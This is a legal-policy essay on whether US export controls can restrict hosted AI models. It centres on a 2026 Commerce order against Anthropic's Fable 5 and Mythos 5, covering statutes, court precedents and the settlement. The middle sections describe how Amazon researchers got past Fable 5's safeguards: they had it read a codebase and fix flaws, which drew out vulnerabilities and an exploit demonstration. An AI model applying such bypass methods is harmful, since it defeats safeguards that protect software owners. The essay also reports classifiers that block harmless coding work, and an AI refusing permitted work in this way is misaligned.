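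Commerce can draw some support from ECRA's statement of policy. Under that section of the U.S. Code, the government should regulate the release of these technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction", so selling a technology as a subscription would not put it beyond control. But the policy concerns "release", which leaves open whether a user of a hosted model receives the technology at all.

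Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its power under that section over technology described in section 1702(b), the provision of sanctions law that protects informational materials. Discussions of the June order have tended to miss this limit. A company that receives a letter based on section 4817 can therefore invoke the protection, if a model or its answers count as informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay says that the EAR lack this protection, which is true of the EAR in general but not of controls based on section 4817.

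### Letters to a single company

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports according to who will receive an item and what they will do with it, even if the item is EAR99. An exporter usually needs a licence under these provisions only if it knows of the restricted use or user. Many of these provisions also let BIS send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain transactions carry an unacceptable risk. The company then needs a licence for those transactions, regardless of what it knew.

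A letter requires much less process than a listing. BIS does not have to publish it, invite comments or get a court's approval. A 2019 version of one such provision, reproduced by LegalFix, allowed only a designated senior official to give or direct the notice, and required a written notice within two working days of an oral one. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so competitors can keep selling similar products until they receive their own letters or BIS issues a general rule.

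Commerce used this power for chips before using it for models. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk of military use, and AMD received a similar notice about its most advanced chips. Investors learned of the restrictions from the companies' disclosures. BIS issued general controls on advanced chips that October. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with the existing rules, also needed a licence, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, often before imposing public restrictions.

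Those letters concerned named products and a limited set of destinations, and nobody doubted that shipping a chip to China was an export. The law is unsettled on whether providing access to a hosted model is an export. A letter from BIS can require a licence for an export, but it cannot change the statutory meaning of "export".

The letter must also stay within the scope of the provision it cites. The June order cited section 744.22. The 2024 text of that section, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, covers military-intelligence users from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and from the countries in groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It applies to those users "wherever located", so a letter could properly cover a Chinese military-intelligence unit's front company in Frankfurt.

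It is uncertain how far beyond such users a letter can extend. BIS could argue that any foreign customer might be acting for one of these units because accounts are easy to disguise, and the provision allows it to act on risk without proof. That argument has some merit for resellers or for countries where diversion is common. It is much weaker for a requirement covering every foreign person, because the regulation's list of countries would then have no effect. A nurse in Norway, for example, is not a plausible military-intelligence user merely because the provider cannot rule it out.

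### Help that Americans give to foreign users

Section 744.6 avoids the dispute about exports because it regulates what US persons do. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Besides the weapons provision BIS mentioned in its 2009 cloud opinion, the section forbids unlicensed support for certain military-intelligence activities abroad. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines support to include "any contract, service, or employment" that a person knows may assist these activities.

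Running a model for someone is naturally described as a service. An American provider that learns a customer belongs to a Chinese military-intelligence unit and keeps the account open is probably providing support, even if the customer never receives controlled technology. The location of the weights makes no difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the military-intelligence provisions in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). In July 2024, it proposed extending them to help for certain military users, military production and other intelligence bodies in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024).

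The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) need not prove what the provider knew if it gives notice first. BIS says it can inform US persons, individually or through the Federal Register, that an activity needs a licence because it could involve prohibited support. This would let BIS name a set of suspect customers and require a licence to serve them. The power is of little use for cutting off foreigners in general, because the activity must still be connected with one of the listed uses or users, and most customers have no such connection.

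### Treasury sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the law lets the government block transactions in property in which a foreign person has an interest. OFAC can therefore ban a service without first finding that any technology has left the country.

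Since September 2024, OFAC has barred Americans from supplying people in Russia with cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. The ban depends on the customer's location, so it does not cover a Russian engineer living in Texas, whereas the deemed export rule does. OFAC could write a similar ban on supplying AI models to people in a sanctioned country. A ban covering all foreigners would be much harder to justify, because the law requires a threat from abroad and a Canadian subscriber is not obviously part of one.

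Sanctions law also contains the Berman Amendment, the protection that section 4817 borrows. Under section 1702(b), the President may not use IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials. The protection covers any format or medium, except for some materials that older export control statutes already restricted. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on it to block Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok, because barring companies from supporting the app would have stopped users from exchanging videos.

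A chatbot's answers are information in the ordinary sense, and a provider could compare its service to TikTok's. The government's best response is that OFAC's regulations generally withhold the statute's protection for information from materials that were not fully created when the transaction took place. A book already exists when a customer orders it, but a model writes its answer after the customer asks. That distinction made sense as a way to keep Americans from producing commissioned work for sanctioned governments. It is harder to justify for a service that sends millions of people short texts on every subject, and courts need not accept OFAC's reading of the statute.

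The Harvard Law Review essay considers sanctions an even weaker basis for the June order than the EAR, partly because OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. It also rejects an executive order on information technology as an alternative basis, because that order targets imports from foreign adversaries. But the existing Russia ban shows that the government can restrict hosted software openly when it names a country and a type of service.

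### What a court can review

Someone harmed by a federal regulation can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and a court can set the regulation aside if the agency skipped public comment, ignored the evidence or misread its statute. But section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, with exceptions for certain penalty and antiboycott proceedings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely relies on this exemption. In November 2026, for instance, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* cited the exemption as the reason for issuing a final rule without notice and comment.

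The comment period in section 4817 still applies despite the exemption, because ECRA itself requires it. But the exemption makes the requirement hard to enforce, because a challenger cannot bring an APA claim and must instead argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the power Congress gave it.

Courts seldom accept the argument that an agency has exceeded its statutory powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company that Commerce had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was unlikely to succeed, because a challenger has to show a clear violation of a specific and mandatory limit. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate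 long throw in American football.

This makes the argument about "release" harder to win in court. ECRA's definition of export includes the release of technology to a foreign person in the United States, but the statute does not define release. Commerce can argue that it applied an undefined word to a new technology, and that any mistake was an ordinary legal error. In a normal APA case, the court would decide for itself what the statute means. Here, a challenger would do better to rely on clearer limits, such as the country list in section 744.22 or the ban on controlling informational materials under section 4817.

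A company can also bring constitutional claims. Courts presume that Congress has not barred them unless it says so clearly, and ECRA does not mention them. The company could argue that a secret, unexplained order denied it due process, or that the order violated the First Amendment. It can also appeal many BIS decisions to the Under Secretary of Commerce, but that appeal stays within the department. Defying the order and contesting the penalty later is dangerous, because wilful violations of ECRA are crimes.

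The company that receives an order is the most obvious plaintiff, since the order directly restricts its business, but it may be reluctant to sue because it depends on the same officials for licences and government contracts. Users can sue if they can trace a concrete injury to the order, and one American customer, Legion Legaltech, sued in June 2026. Foreign users in the United States can also raise constitutional claims. Those abroad are in a much weaker position because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights.

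Congress has a separate check under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress and lets Congress overturn them. In May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined Commerce's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. As Pillsbury explains, GAO found that this promise was itself a rule under the Act. Commerce had not submitted it. The decision had little practical effect on 4E091, but it suggests that agencies may have to submit even informal changes in export policy to Congress.

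### Export licensing and the First Amendment

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a military technology. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The regulations gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no prompt court review.

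The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Other judges may therefore adopt the well-reasoned argument in *Bernstein*, but it does not bind them.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. BIS had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes computers do things, the court said the government may regulate it if the rule serves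 an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The encryption rules had since changed, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they met this test.

Neither case would help much in challenging a licence requirement for model weights. People read source code and discuss it, but nobody learns an idea by reading the billions of numbers in a weights file. The *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on object code, which weights resemble more than they resemble source code. A narrow licence requirement for sending weights abroad would therefore have a good chance of surviving a challenge, particularly if it exempted published weights as 4E091 did.

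The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger in one respect, because they are usually ordinary language that a person reads. American law protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, and the reader's interest is the same whoever or whatever wrote the text. The developer can also argue that it chose the training data and shaped how the model responds, somewhat as an editor shapes a magazine. If the answers are speech, an export order has the faults identified in *Bernstein*: people need permission in advance, officials have broad discretion, and ECRA rules out ordinary judicial review.

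The main counterargument is that Bernstein and Junger were people with something to say, whereas no person at an AI company decides on a particular answer or even knows what it will be. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, although she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. Restricting a model that breaks into a network is also closer to regulating conduct than restricting one that explains how a computer virus works, because the words it produces are instructions to other software.

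Even if a model's answers are speech, the government can restrict some of them. *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) upheld arms export controls on technical information when the exporter knew or had reason to know that the recipient would use it for weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a ban on giving expert advice and training to designated terrorist groups, even when the advice concerned peaceful aims. Those decisions support controls like section 744.6, which require a dangerous recipient and depend on what the provider knows.

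They offer less support for denying a model to all foreigners. The government could defend such an order as neutral, since it applies equally to poems and to missile designs. But that breadth is also its weakness under *Junger*, because nearly all the speech it stops is unrelated to the danger. A court would ask why the government could not block certain subjects or exclude certain customers, and it would probably defer to officials more readily on how serious the threat is than on whether every foreigner must be cut off.

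## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce has applied the deemed export rule to hosted access in only one publicly known case. For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement after Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

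### The release and Amazon's report

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block the model's response if a request looks dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from getting anything useful for an attack.

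Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, while a narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour. Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon shared its report with administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

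A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and that the government had not objected. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security that directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before releasing them. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of that executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

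### The letter of 12 June

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" it did not describe. Anthropic did not comply. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

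The 90-minute deadline came from the phone call, which was a request. The licence requirement began with the letter and took effect immediately, with no grace period. Some later accounts merge the call and the letter. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the directive.

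Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (NewsTimes, 2026, in a report from Bloomberg). The destination clause would cover an American using the models in Paris, and the "foreign person" clause would cover a French student using them in Boston. Americans and green-card holders in the United States could still use both models without a licence.

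The sentence does not mention prompts, chat services or APIs. If answering a prompt does not export the model, requiring a licence to export the model does not affect ordinary users. But Anthropic understood the letter as an order to suspend access, and Lutnick apparently meant it that way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

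Anthropic could in theory have kept the service running and argued that it was exporting nothing, but the risk would have been serious. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter.

Lutnick relied on section 4817, which covers emerging technology, and section 744.22, which covers military-intelligence users. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power under section 4817 before.

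*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News) reports that the letter allowed Anthropic to apply for permission through BIS's online licensing portal, and that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it. The application process was of little practical use for a public service, because BIS normally allows one foreign person per deemed export application and Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

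### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. on Friday, roughly a day after Amazon's call. Anthropic also disabled Mythos 5 but kept its other models running. It explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Blocking foreign network addresses would still have let in foreign persons living in the United States, and serving only American companies would have let in their foreign staff. Asking every user for proof of citizenship or residency would have required a system for collecting and checking documents, which would have taken much longer than an evening to build. If the order had let Anthropic rely on users' own declarations, as the encryption rules partly do, the models might have stayed available to Americans.

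The order therefore took effect very quickly, because Anthropic hosted the models and could turn them off centrally. But it was extremely imprecise, because it used nationality as the test for a service that does not record it. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so most of the people the order newly cut off were Americans, citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. The government could fairly respond that such blocks are easy to get around, and could argue that only a complete shutdown would reliably stop a disguised Chinese user. But that argument supports withdrawing the models from everyone, which the letter did not formally require.

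### The dispute over the jailbreak

Officials gave two kinds of reasons for the order, one of which was about who might use the models. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain them. He gave no evidence for this risk in the letter, and Anthropic said it received no specific details of the concern. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also raises the possibility that China could copy the model through distillation.

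The other reason was Anthropic's behaviour. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior White House official told Politico the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Another official complained to Fox Business of "recklessness" and claimed that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this, saying that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything, since nobody had told it what was wrong.

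Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak was trivial. In its statement on the night of the order, the company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic added that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a finding like this, new model releases would essentially stop.

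In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an exploit, but it supported its central claim with tests. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and smaller models.

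Some outside experts agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions software defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took useful tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

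Anthropic has the stronger case about what Amazon demonstrated. Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat it. Officials have said that the government did its own tests, but they have not given comparable results.

The government may have been concerned about more than the flaws in the report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying abilities, so only the safeguards kept the public from using them in full. An official could reasonably worry that a state intelligence service would get further than Amazon's researchers had in a few days. Anthropic responded that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. That would explain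 why Commerce singled out Anthropic, but not why it drew the line at nationality, since a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, led much of the technical discussion. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived hoping to prove it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, decided that Anthropic's changes were not good enough, and the company made more.

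The main result was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concedes the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, it is less clear why the models had to go offline while Anthropic improved them.

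Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, partly restored access to Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

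The second letter's rule was much more workable than the first's. If an American electricity company employed a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, Anthropic would have needed to know her citizenship under the 12 June letter, but only whether her employer was on the list under the second. Every organisation left off the list remained subject to the first letter, and officials did not publish criteria for getting on the list.

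Oddly, the second letter restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the version designed for the public, remained restricted. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known organisations more than they trusted the classifiers. It is harder to explain for Anthropic's foreign employees, who could now use Mythos 5 without a licence but still formally needed one for the safer version of the same model.

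On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In the third letter, he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

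Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 for users worldwide on its own services on 1 July, with access through other cloud providers to follow. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations even though it no longer needed an export licence. Anthropic was still working with the government on extending it to more partners in the United States and abroad.

Anthropic also published its own list of commitments, which goes further than the reported terms of the letter:

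- It will give designated government partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
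- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Commerce used a licence requirement on two models to obtain promises about models Anthropic had not yet built, although no export regulation requires a developer to agree release protocols with the government. Some of this cooperation was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

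Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Fortune (2026) put the company's valuation at $965 billion after a recent funding round and called the controls an existential threat, because competitors could keep selling while Anthropic could not. The company had also filed to list its shares. A lawsuit might have taken months, while Lutnick could restore access with a letter. His control over the timing probably mattered more to the negotiations than the strength of his legal argument.

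But the government's bargaining power was limited, because its own infrastructure operators wanted Mythos 5 for defence, and security experts and allied governments were complaining. Anthropic got Fable 5 back for users of every nationality, so the final settlement contained no version of the rule Commerce had imposed on 12 June.

### Foreign employees, customers and allies

The order applied to Anthropic's own staff. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs, and those on temporary visas could no longer legally use them. The order's legal basis was strongest where these employees worked directly with the weights and code.

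Other employers had to consider the same issue. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. Before the order, American companies that gave their staff a chatbot had little reason to ask which employees were foreign persons.

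The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the foreign users who lost access. It had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the release and was still evaluating the models when they went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order, which was prompted by a jailbreak, stopped the institute from looking for more jailbreaks.

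Politicians abroad said the shutdown showed the risk of depending on foreign technology. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a country that relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. At the G7 summit in France a few days later, allied leaders called for cooperation on safety standards.

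It is unclear how much the order changed what these governments did, because some of their plans predated it. Bracy notes that the European Commission had proposed a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, and that Canada had published a national AI strategy with similar aims the week before the shutdown. The order gave supporters of those plans a strong example to cite.

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) made the commercial version of the argument in a letter to senior officials on 3 August. They warned that customers would plan around possible sudden shutdowns by adopting Chinese models. As evidence, they said that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, and that a company investigating a security breach turned to a Chinese model because American models refused to help. The share price reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show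 that customers left. The security breach example concerns overcautious safeguards and has little to do with export controls, although Anthropic's new classifier may add to that problem.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion said the loss of access was causing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it could not recover the competitive position it was losing. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

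Legion LegalTech claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that the order violated the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company argued that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model. It also argued, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which IEEPA protects.

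Legion first had to connect its losses to the government. The letter restricted Anthropic, which had chosen to cut off Americans as well as foreigners, so the government could have blamed the company for part of the harm. Legion anticipated this argument in its complaint, stating that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement (quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). The Canadian developers strengthened Legion's position because the order barred them from using the models no matter how Anthropic chose to comply.

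ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would have been a further obstacle, but Legion dropped the suit before the court reached that issue. It did so after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

No court has therefore decided whether Commerce can require a licence for hosted access. Anthropic's compliance is not evidence that the order was lawful, because a company facing criminal penalties and losing customers would probably have complied even if the order's legal basis was weak. The withdrawal is not evidence that the order was unlawful either, because Lutnick did not concede this and kept the option of issuing the same order again.

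### Questions from Congress and the next model

On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard. They asked for the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use. They also asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip it. They requested answers by 26 June.

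S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had confirmed at a House budget hearing that there was no interagency review and said that none was required. He explained that "is-informed" letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review licence applications.

That may well be correct for a letter based on section 744.22 alone, but it does not answer the question the four members had asked. Lutnick also relied on section 4817, which requires several agencies to take part in identifying a technology before Commerce controls it. That requirement is separate from the procedure for reviewing a licence application.

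Kessler also rejected the suggestion that a call from Amazon's chief executive had led to the order. He said officials had acted on their own assessment of how dangerous the model's spread would be. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he replied that this was CAISI's job. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

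Another member, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. A commentary from CEPA, a think tank, concludes that the controls on Anthropic turned voluntary review into required oversight. Kessler's answer supports that view. The executive order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to share a model, but the threat of another letter can serve as one.

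OpenAI's next release suggests that the threat of export controls may be enough to make a developer restrict access. On 26 June, the company limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limits and called them a short-term step. The five senators who wrote in August described OpenAI's limits as the result of discussions with the administration, and they cited no export control letter to any developer except Anthropic. They asked officials whether they planned to use export controls again against foreign nationals inside the United States.

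BIS does not have to publish these letters, so another company could have received one without the public knowing. But Commerce may rarely need to send them, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and may agree to a request without a letter. If a company does agree, its customers have no order to challenge in court.

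## How deemed export rules have been enforced against employers and universities

Before June 2026, BIS used the deemed export rule mainly against employers that had let foreign staff work with controlled designs without a licence. Few cases are known, and the fines are small compared with those for shipping goods to barred buyers. In most of the cases described below, the company reported the violation itself. BIS also relied on facts that employers normally know about their staff but AI providers normally don't know about their users.

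### How violations come to light

Customs officers cannot inspect a conversation in a laboratory, so BIS learns of deemed exports largely from paperwork and from what companies choose to tell it.

Since February 2011, employers have had to complete an export control certification when they petition for foreign workers on H-1B visas (skilled occupations), L-1 visas (transfers within a company) or O-1A visas (extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business). The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR and determined whether it needs a licence to release technology to the worker. If it needs one, it must keep the worker away from the technology until it has the licence.

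The employer signs the petition under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false answer is an offence in itself. But the government does not learn from the certification what technology the employer holds. The certification also does not cover people who arrive by other routes, such as a graduate student working in a laboratory on a student visa.

A licence application can expose a past violation because it names the person and the technology. If that person has already been using the technology, the company has documented its own offence. Other violations turn up in internal reviews, and companies often disclose them in the hope of lenient treatment. BIS seldom fines a company that comes forward. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes the cases that do end in fines as a small group that tends to involve high national security priorities. The published orders therefore probably cover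 only a fraction of the violations that companies have reported.

### How many people need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 942 deemed export applications in 2021. BIS reported that in 2022 it approved all six applications it reviewed for Taiwanese nationals, and that these made up 0.4% of deemed export and reexport applications worldwide. The total for 2022 was therefore probably about 1,500. It may not be comparable with the 2021 total, because it includes releases by foreign companies to employees from third countries. Both totals are small compared with the 39,045 export and reexport applications that BIS reviewed in 2022.

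The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists a total of about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days. It gives no separate figure for deemed exports.

Commerce approved 822 deemed export applications and rejected three in fiscal year 2001, the year before GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the system. Of the approvals, 72% were for Chinese nationals. A year later, deemed exports accounted for 40% of the 777 licences approved for China, or roughly 310, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS during 2002.

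These numbers now leave out many people who work with some of the most sensitive technology. When BIS restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it excluded deemed exports from the new licence requirements. A company could therefore release the related technology and source code to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence under those controls. The exclusion was still in place when the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* in September 2024.

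BIS officials told the inspector general that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some Chinese employees would pass on what they learned. Most public commenters agreed, arguing that a licence requirement would hamper recruitment and force companies to remove experienced staff. BIS thus exempted Chinese engineers working on the chips that AI depends on. Its reasons apply at least as well to foreign engineers at AI companies, but in June 2026 Commerce made no such exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees, or for foreign users such as a Canadian with a chat account.

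### What happened to the companies

The case that most resembles hosted access involved Intevac, a California company that made equipment for producing hard disks. In January 2007, Intevac gave a Russian employee in Santa Clara a login and password for a server that held drawings and blueprints for parts. The technology fell under ECCN 3E001, an entry for electronics, and he needed a licence to see it. Intevac applied for one that June and received it in September. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc* (2014), Intevac made three more releases while the application was pending, and BIS charged those as knowing violations.

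In a fifth charge, BIS treated access to a file as an export to China. In May 2010, an employee of Intevac's subsidiary in Shenzhen had used a company login to open a file containing controlled drawings on a server in Santa Clara. Intevac disclosed the violations itself and paid $115,000 without admitting or denying the charges.

Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"* (2014), a law firm's note on the settlement, called BIS's approach aggressive, partly because the agency described the release to the Russian employee as giving him a password that let him view the files. BIS has since said that potential access is not a release, so it would probably now have to show that he looked at the drawings. The Shenzhen charge would be valid under either interpretation, because that employee opened the file.

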